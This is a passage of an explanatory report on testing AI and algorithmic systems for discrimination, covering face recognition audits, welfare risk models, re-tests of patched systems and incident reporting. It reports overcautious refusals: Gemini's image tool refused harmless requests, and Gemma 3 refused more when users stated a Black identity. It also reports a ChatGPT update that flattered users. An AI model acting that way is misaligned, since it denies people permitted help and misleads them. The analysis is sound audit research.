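*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the largest of these investigations, tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people for the US standards institute NIST. These algorithms match photos of the same person, whereas the better-known Gender Shades audit tested software that guesses a person's sex. The rate of false positives, in which an algorithm matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor below 3. With US arrest photos, false positives were most common for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had higher false positive rates than men.

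The pattern was not universal. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives can differ between groups even with excellent photos, and one possible cause is training the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

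NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, includes a newer example that also shows large gaps. Compared with the rate for Eastern European women, the false positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. These rates come from searching a whole database, so they also depend on who is in it. The test database had 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches are rare and almost always within the same group, adjusting for group size reduces the factor of 200 to about 60 and raises the factor of 19 to about 50, so the difference between East Asian and West African women is much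 smaller than in the raw figures.

#### The British tests

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan version 5.5, the software police were using to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photos, with equal numbers from six groups. When a volunteer's photo was in the database, the software put it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

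That near-perfect score says nothing about searches for someone who isn't there. For these, the laboratory measured how often the software returned at least one wrong person whose similarity score was above a set threshold. The results, in percent, depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | White women | White men | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | Correct match found, all groups |
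|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 97.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 99.0 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 20.9 | 15.8 | 99.5 |
| 0.70 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 48.0 | 38.6 | 99.8 |

At 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times that for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from 10 to 57 percentage points. The same algorithm can therefore look bad or defensible depending on whether someone quotes the ratio at 0.80 or the tiny rates at 0.85, where the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant.

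In the table, nearly all the false positives for Black people at 0.80 came from searches for women, and the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4%. This was a different system from the one in New York, but it shows that an average for Black people may not apply to a man like Williams.

Police knew about the problem before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the 25,000 searches a month given in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), that is a drop from 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

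It's unclear how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches only from 99.0% to 91.9% and eliminated false positives. The drop in practice may have been much steeper because most of the lost leads were wrong, or because real surveillance images are poor, so even correct matches get low scores. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not disclose the current threshold. The government says the software finds over 99% of true matches at the police's setting, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

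The police also had a choice of software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had reached version 5.9, which Cognitec says is much less biased. The Home Office instead bought a replacement from another company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement, tested on the same volunteers, made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. Some gaps reappeared outside that range. At a very strict setting, for example, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

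The most recent test concerns live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between groups at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, but a significant difference in false alerts at 50 and below. At 55, only three volunteers triggered false alerts (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man), which is too few to establish bias or rule it out. White people made up 42% of the volunteers, so even if everyone had the same risk, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the three was white.

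#### From error rates to arrests

A biased algorithm does not necessarily produce biased arrests. Grother and colleagues point out that investigators often use no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for every search, even when the person is not in the database. They call group differences in the false positive rate "immaterial" in such cases, because the rate is 100% for everyone and the outcome depends on the people who review the list.

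Facial recognition software determines whose faces appear in the list of candidates a search returns. The National Physical Laboratory measured this by looking at the top wrong candidate in each search. With equal numbers of searches for all six demographic groups and no threshold, 20% of these candidates were Black women and 13% were white men. With a threshold of 0.70, the figures were 37% and 4%.

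But police don't search for all groups equally often. When the laboratory weighted its searches to match arrests in England and Wales, white men's share of the wrong candidates at 0.70 rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the wrong candidates, while Black men made up 9% and 16%, and Asian men 7% and 27%. In this calculation, police activity and the algorithm both affect who comes under suspicion.

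As a final safeguard, British rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to examine each facial recognition match and look for other evidence. Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury after facial recognition software linked him to a burglary 100 miles away, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Choudhury said that the officers who came to interview him knew from the footage that he was not the suspect. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police commissioners, criticised the software's "in-built bias" and the lack of adequate safeguards.

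The safeguards failed in Williams's case even though the information needed to clear him was easy to get. His height alone should have raised doubts. Detroit and Indiana forbid police to put a facial recognition match in a line-up unless other evidence connects the person to the crime, but New York has no such rule. An algorithm with equal error rates for every group could still have led to this arrest. The tests make it plausible that such errors affect some groups more often, but they don't establish that bias in the software caused this one.

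### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks what they were entitled to. In 2014, it stopped payments to several hundred families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. Parents appealed individually, and officials and courts treated each case as a dispute over one family's paperwork. The Dutch National Ombudsman looked at 232 of the families together and, in the 2017 report *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, found that the authority had been disproportionately harsh to them.

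Much of the damage came from a repayment rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority could demand back the entire year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

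A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the government and the tax authority. By then, officials estimated that the scandal had harmed about 26,000 parents. The government resigned in January 2021.

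The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had the power to demand documents and explanations, investigated the tax authority's use of nationality. In 2020, it reported that the tax authority had used Dutch citizenship as one indicator in a model that scored applications for risk. The tax authority had also used nationality in its search for organised fraud and kept unneeded records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. The regulator found all three practices unlawful, and found that using nationality to select people for checks was discriminatory.

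According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the risk model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, then gave each new application a score. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications but did not see why the model had picked them. Using citizenship as an input allowed direct discrimination. The model could also have learned officials' own suspicions from their past decisions, and removing citizenship would not have removed those.

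The model was only part of the scandal, though. The Eindhoven families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their agency, not because an algorithm had given them high scores. The repayment rule could ruin a family no matter how the authority had selected it for checks. These inquiries relied mainly on documents and testimony, which are good evidence of what the rules were and which data the model used. Investigators would need to rescore the applications with only nationality changed to find out how many extra families the model flagged because of it.

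### How well the incidents predicted the findings

The Twitter examples correctly suggested a racial preference but made a modest one look nearly absolute. Anyone judging the Dutch cases separately would have underestimated the pattern, because each looked like one family's failure to keep receipts. The Apple Card complaints described real differences between spouses, but comparing spouses is a poor test of sex discrimination because two people can share a home and a bank account and still have very different credit records.

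The findings also depend on which people the investigators treated as comparable. The New York regulator compared men and women with similar credit records. Yee and colleagues compared any two people who might appear in a photo, without adjusting for contrast or anything else. If they had matched the photos on contrast, the racial gap might have shrunk or vanished. The regulator might have found a large gap between women and men if it had compared all women with all men. The two results therefore don't show that Twitter's software was more discriminatory than Goldman Sachs's.

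In three of the cases, an important cause lay outside the software, so an audit of the model alone would miss it. Even with the software fixed, New York's detectives could have arrested someone after a weak match and a line-up, the Dutch authority could have demanded repayment of a full year's benefit over a small discrepancy, and Apple would have required spouses to apply separately.

We also can't use these four cases to estimate how often complaints about AI are justified, because incidents chosen for investigation are not a random sample. Apple's accusers included one of its founders, and Twitter's users could produce new examples in seconds. Williams had lawyers who obtained police records and phone data. The Dutch families had to wait years for a full inquiry, even with the Ombudsman on their side. The selection may favour complaints with unusually strong evidence or just those with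 famous complainants, so we don't know whether these cases overstate or understate the share of complaints that are justified. Many people also never complain. The wives in the Apple Card case could see their husbands' limits, but a single woman with an unfairly low limit would have had nobody to compare it with.

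## What happens when a patched system is tested again

Few complaints lead to an inquiry with access to a bank's files, but anyone who can use a product can test it again after the company says it has fixed a problem. A re-test can show whether the fix removed the cause or only stopped the result that people had complained about.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos is an app that sorts pictures by their content. In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, the company also promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

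WIRED loaded 40,000 images into Google Photos for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). Searches found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". They also found baboons, orangutans and, if the word "monkey" was left out, capuchin monkeys. This suggests that certain words were blocked, because software that couldn't recognise primates would have missed these animals too. Google confirmed that it had blocked the four terms.

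Five years later, the block seemed to cover more primates. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports a test with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but still no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and it no longer found baboons or orangutans. Lemurs were the only primates it found. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

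Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had worked with the Photos team, defended the block, arguing that people rarely need to label a gorilla, while a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. The block did prevent the insult, but it also made the obvious re-test uninformative. If the app never uses the word "gorilla", no Black person's photo will get that label, whether or not Google has repaired the underlying model.

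Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the software on too few photos of Black people. Another source said that Google's Nest home camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests years later, and that the company fixed this before release. This suggests that the cause of the original error outlasted the block, although it is one unnamed person's account and the camera may have used different software.

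Google Lens, which searches the web using a photo, would not name a gorilla but returned pictures of other gorillas. It could evidently recognise the animal, but this doesn't show how often it confuses people with animals. Testers could measure that by giving Lens many photos of people with different skin tones and counting how often the matching pictures show animals.

Google Photos has since added a second search, Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models. Google has combined it with the older search to speed up simple queries such as "dogs". Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reports that users will get a switch to bring back the older version. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the gorilla test on Ask Photos. A new test would have to cover both searches, because a block in one might not apply to the other.

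### "CEO" and "CEO United States"

In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington found that image searches for occupations including "CEO" showed too few women. Google later said it had fixed this. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) checked by searching for ten occupations on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, with and without an added term such as "United States". According to the University of Washington, they collected the top 200 images from each search and used volunteers and software to classify the faces as male or female.

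A Google search for "CEO" now returned a share of women that matched US employment statistics, but a search for "CEO United States" returned fewer. The gap varied by occupation and sometimes closed further down the results. Shah compared fixing one search term at a time to "whack-a-mole".

A patch confined to the reported search would produce this result, but so could the absence of a narrow patch if image searches are sensitive to wording in general. Adding a term also changed the results on the other three search engines. If their owners had made no fix like Google's, sensitivity to wording may explain Google's results too.

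Employment statistics may also be the wrong benchmark for the longer search, "CEO United States". They cover chief executives at firms of all sizes, but the search might mostly return the heads of very large companies, who are less often women. The pictures would then be typical of that smaller group but would still misrepresent chief executives as a whole.

It would help a lot to know the share of women in the longer search's results before the fix. If the share had risen from 10% to 28% for "CEO" and from 5% to 15% for "CEO United States", the fix would have spread to the second search, but not far enough. If the share for the second search had stayed at 5%, the fix would appear to cover only one phrase.

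Feng and Shah also tried three ways to re-order the images without relying on the wording of the search. For terms with a large gap, such as "biologist United States", all three reduced the gap, including one that shuffled results at random. For terms with a small gap, such as "truck driver United States", only the method that used the employment statistics helped.

### Stated race and dialect in language models

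Companies train language models, the software behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text. Many then use human feedback training, which adjusts the model based on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it less offensive. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues investigated whether this training removes racial stereotypes or only stops models from expressing them openly.

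One study paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with translations into standard American English. The researchers put both versions into sentences such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be' and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". These sentences never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly.

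GPT-4's top words for African Americans were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top words for people who wrote in African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The closest thing to a before-and-after test compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the average rating of the words the model associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for words associated with African American English went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could easily explain. An auditor who had only asked openly about race would have concluded that the problem was solved.

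Hofmann and colleagues also gave models invented criminal trials in which a tweet was the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant wrote in the dialect and 62.1% when the tweet was in standard English. When sentencing murderers, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with dialect tweets and 22.8% with standard English tweets. These figures show that dialect can change a model's decision, but we can't use them to estimate its effect in a real court, because no court decides a case on a tweet alone.

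Newer models have a similar split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When only the name in a short biography changed, all 19 were more likely to call a person with a Black name hireable, by an average of 3 percentage points. When the same self-introduction appeared in African American English instead of standard English, all 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable, by an average of 31 points.

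Törnberg suggests that companies may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily find. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models before and after such a correction. It also used only 15 pairs of introductions, with no informal version without the dialect, so some of the penalty could be for informality in general. Hofmann and colleagues checked this in older models and found that a general bias against non-standard English could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

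If dialect has no bearing on a job, penalising it works much like Duke Power's diploma requirement.

#### The repair that depended on the format

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had three models score them on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The gap between dialects was generally larger when a model scored both tweets together than when it scored them separately. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. This matters for hiring because employers often want to rank applicants against each other.

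The researchers then tried to repair the bias by training a version of Meta's Llama model to give each dialect tweet the score it had originally given the standard version. When the model scored tweets separately, the gap shrank for half of the traits. When it scored them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Re-testing only with separate scoring would have made the repair look much better than it was.

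Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling a tweet as African American English often made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues had found that models responded more positively when race was explicit, but their test named a racial group without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled text that was already in dialect. A model might well respond positively to a question about a racial group and negatively to a labelled tweet.

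#### When stating an identity is worse

A dialect doesn't always get the worse treatment. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either stated an identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or gave the instruction in African American or Singaporean English.

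One model, Google's Gemma 3, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. With dialect instead of a stated identity, the gap was only 0.6 points. (The other model never refused.)

Haq and Saldías attribute this to safety training that reacts to identity words. Their breakdown makes that less certain, because only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were explicit policy refusals. Most of the rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which could mean the model misunderstood the task. But misunderstanding alone would not explain the racial gap, since the stated identities differed by a single word.

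Dialect users also got blunter answers. When asked about former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred vaguely to "legal trouble" if the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but mentioned a corruption conviction if the user wrote in dialect. The blunter answer is arguably better. The researchers wrote only one instruction for each dialect, so natural speech might produce different results.

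### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city still found a lot of bias when it tested the model.

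Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model by citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
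| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

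As a remedy, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, it gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more to those that had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants. When the city tested the new model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

Then the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the reweighting had widened an existing gap between full-time parents and people without children, a gap the city had not checked.

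It isn't clear why the direction of the bias changed. The model flagged too many people overall, probably because over half of its training cases had deserved investigation, compared with about 7% of beneficiaries flagged by caseworkers. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low one does not by itself explain why women and Dutch applicants did worse.

Chance may have contributed too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of men and 18.3% of women, so the women's rate was 22% higher. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 8 times in 100. If the rates were 30.0% and 36.6%, the women's rate would still be 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise only about 5 times in 1,000.

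Another possibility is that the investigators checking the flags had changed their standards, because a flag only counted as wrong if they thought so. The caseworkers' own selections had also been more likely to wrongly target women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that did worse in the pilot.

The city stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to having caseworkers make the selection. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still includes the city's claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim came from tests before the pilot. The city could not check whether it still held during the pilot, because the model had entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection.

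### Gemini's image generator

An attempt to prevent a known bias can also go too far. In February 2024, Google added a tool for creating pictures of people to its Gemini app. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

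The Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained the cause in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had adjusted the tool to show a range of people when a user asked for football players, for example, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The tool had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

This adjustment would have passed a re-test that used only requests like "a football player". Testers also needed to try requests that specified a race or a historical setting, which the adjustment should not have affected.

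Two years later, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested a newer Gemini image model and one from OpenAI with requests that did not specify race or sex. Both overwhelmingly produced white, light-skinned people. The public failure of Google's earlier correction had not led to a lasting solution in the newer model. The results do not show whether Google had returned to the original bias, because the paper tested a different model and had no matching results from 2024.

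### Gender Shades and the companies nobody audited

The clearest success came from a planned audit. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photo. Their Gender Shades audit used a set of faces roughly balanced by sex and by lighter and darker skin. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin. The auditors gave the companies the results in December 2017 and published them in February 2018.

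A follow-up audit in August 2018 used the same photos and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three audited companies had all released new versions. Their error rates for women with darker skin fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while the rates for men with lighter skin hardly changed, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because the software improved for the women.

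In 2018, the gaps at Amazon and Kairos resembled those of the audited companies a year earlier, which suggests that the rest of the industry had not improved as quickly. But without 2017 figures for these two, nobody can tell how much they had improved, and two companies make a very small comparison group. The follow-up therefore supports the idea that the audit prompted the repairs but doesn't prove it.

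Companies can also improve their results on a particular test without improving as much elsewhere. The auditors had not given the companies the photos, but their paper explained how to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its new software on its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for women with darker skin, while the follow-up audit found 17.0%. Much of the difference may be because IBM counted only answers the software gave with at least 99% confidence.

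The repair also applied to only one task. In 2019, NIST tested software for a different task, matching two photos of the same person, and still found large gaps between groups in many algorithms.

### How to re-test a patched system

Testers should start by recording the original fault as exactly as they can, including the wording, date, place, software version and how often it appeared. Without this record, they can't tell whether a better result comes from an improvement in the system or a change in the test. The Google search for "I'm alone with an African" shows how the remaining steps could work.

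1. Repeat the same search. If the hostile answer comes back, the patch has failed or has not reached every user. If it doesn't, the number of attempts matters. A fault that used to appear one time in five would stay away for ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time by luck alone, but for 20 attempts only about 1% of the time. If Google now shows no AI answer at all, testers should record a block, because they can no longer see whether the cause remains.

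2. Try close variants, such as "an African man is in the lift with me". If these still fail, Google has probably fixed only the reported phrase. Testers should choose the variants in advance and publish all the results. If each answer has a 1% chance of going wrong at random, someone who tries 100 variants has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad answer.

3. Replace the stated identity with indirect signs of it, such as a name, a dialect or a neighbourhood. If only these versions fail, the company has dealt with open bias and left indirect bias in place. A dialect test also needs a version in equally informal language without the dialect, so that testers don't mistake a penalty for slang for a racial one.

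4. Test other groups, including those that nobody complained about, and requests where the correction should make no difference. New faults here suggest that the patch moved the disparity or overcorrected, though only a comparison with results from before the patch can confirm it.

5. Run the same tests on later versions and, where possible, on real cases. If the fault returns in a new version, the repair did not carry over. It helps to keep some of the test inputs secret so that the company cannot tune its software to them, and to run everything on a similar product that nobody has patched.

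If none of the five steps reveals the fault, the company has probably repaired the cause, at least for the kinds of input tested. If the fault keeps returning on related inputs, the defect may still be local, because a system can keep mishandling a phrase after several attempts to fix the problem.

Even a patch that fails every step does not prove that anyone has lost a job, a loan or a benefit. To infer hiring discrimination from the dialect experiments, we would need to know that an employer uses one of these models, that the model receives text in the applicants' own words, and that its scores affect who gets an interview. A recruiter might overrule the model, or the employer might give it only a list of qualifications. A successful patch to a chatbot also does not show whether a hiring tool built on the same model is fixed, since the employer may use different instructions and an older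 version.

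## Finding a pattern in many individual reports

Anyone can re-test a search engine, but a rejected job applicant can't rerun the employer's software under a different name. The applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether it was bad luck. If hundreds of applicants reported their experiences, someone could compare them and check whether any group appears more often than expected.

People use the term "incident database" for two different kinds of collection. Catalogues list events reported in the news that involve any AI system. Reporting systems collect individuals' experiences with one product, such as a vaccine. AI has several large catalogues, but a reporting system is much better suited to finding out whether one group suffers more harm than others.

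### Catalogues of news reports

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles. Its editors group the articles about one event into a single incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it held 1,460 incidents by 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions. The catalogue therefore partly reflects what a small number of people happen to read.

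The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor that uses language models to sort news coverage. It listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a month later may count as a new incident.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two catalogues with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. They gave each incident one of 24 risk types, including discrimination, then examined more closely the 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Their percentages imply that roughly 125 to 150 of these, or about 7%, were mainly about discrimination. Discrimination's share of all 9,001 could be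 quite different, because deliberate misuse, such as deepfake scams, makes up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the 1,901.

An older count, by Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) in *AI for All*, was far higher. They read 551 entries from the AI Incident Database and 575 from AIAAIC, collected in 2023, and judged almost half to be related to diversity and inclusion, most often to race, gender or age. Their category was broader than discrimination and could include incidents whose main harm was something else. Deepfake cases were also rare in the AI Incident Database before 2023, so the mix of incidents has since changed. A count of "discrimination incidents" therefore depends heavily on who classified the incidents and when.

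Entries also differ widely in how many people they involve. One might describe a single insulted user, and another a tool that turned away thousands of applicants. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database can link many reports to one incident and has a separate label, "variant", for later events with similar causes and harms.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

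The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents of all kinds in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an increase of 55%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years.

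These increases could come from wider use or more reporting instead of more harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in a case unrelated to discrimination. They estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged, or failed to discourage, users who sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The researchers estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but that all conversations on the subject tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The researchers gave a probability of only about 59% that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

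A catalogue can also miss changes in the number of harmful events. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database's monthly count of self-driving incidents with the collisions that companies must report to California. The catalogue never had more than 4 in a month, while California had up to 22, and the correlation between them was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Some of the mismatch arises because the catalogue also covers incidents outside California. But if news reports track car crashes this poorly, they are unlikely to do better with refused loans, which are less visible.

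Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a harm enters an incident catalogue. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The catalogue must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. Differences at each step multiply. If an insulting chatbot answer had a 90% chance of passing each step and a biased credit refusal had a 30% chance, about 53% of the insults would reach the catalogue, but only 0.07% of the refusals. The catalogue would contain more insults even if biased refusals were 700 times as common.

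### Collecting reports about one system

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach, in which people report their own experiences with a specific system and an administrator analyses the reports together. They base it mainly on VAERS, the US government's database of health problems after vaccination. VAERS staff look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate them.

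Collecting complaints isn't enough on its own. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards customers' complaints to banks, which have to respond to each one. Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing these complaints together, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such analysis.

Social media can sometimes reveal such patterns informally. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after release, when users complained that it flattered them and encouraged dangerous ideas. That fault affected many kinds of users and produced funny screenshots. A fault that affects only a small group, or that nobody can turn into a popular post, is much less likely to get such a quick response.

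### The reporting test, step by step

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test for unequal harm using only the reports and some facts about the people who use the system. The administrator starts by defining the harm, such as a bank refusing a well-qualified applicant, and the reference population, which is everyone who dealt with the system and could have reported a harm. The administrator also lists the groups to check, which can overlap, so one person might belong to the groups for women, people over 65 and women over 65.

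For each group $G$, the test compares two shares:

- $p_G$, the group's share of the reference population
- $q_G$, the group's share of the people who send in reports, in the long run

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and 10% of reports, it is not overrepresented. The administrator chooses a threshold, $\beta$ (beta), for how much overrepresentation should raise an alarm. With $\beta = 2$, the test raises an alarm when there is convincing evidence that $q_G$ is more than twice $p_G$, or above 20% in this example.

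Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator will want to check them continually. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues offer several tests that avoid this problem, and the one that performed best overall treats each report as a bet.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above 20%. With a moderate bet, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the true share is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance of ever reaching $10 is then at most one in ten, no matter how long the game lasts. An administrator who raises the alarm at $10 can therefore check after every report and still have at most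 a 10% risk of a false alarm. If the group's true share is 40%, the money grows by about 7% per report and reaches $10 after about 32 reports. (The real test adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.)

Testing 115 groups, each with a 10% risk of a false alarm, would very likely produce at least one. A Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the permitted risk by the number of groups, so the gambler now needs $1,150 instead of $10. Because the money compounds, reaching that amount takes only about 99 reports instead of 32.

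### From extra reports to extra harm

Greater harm and readier reporting enter a group's overrepresentation as separate factors:

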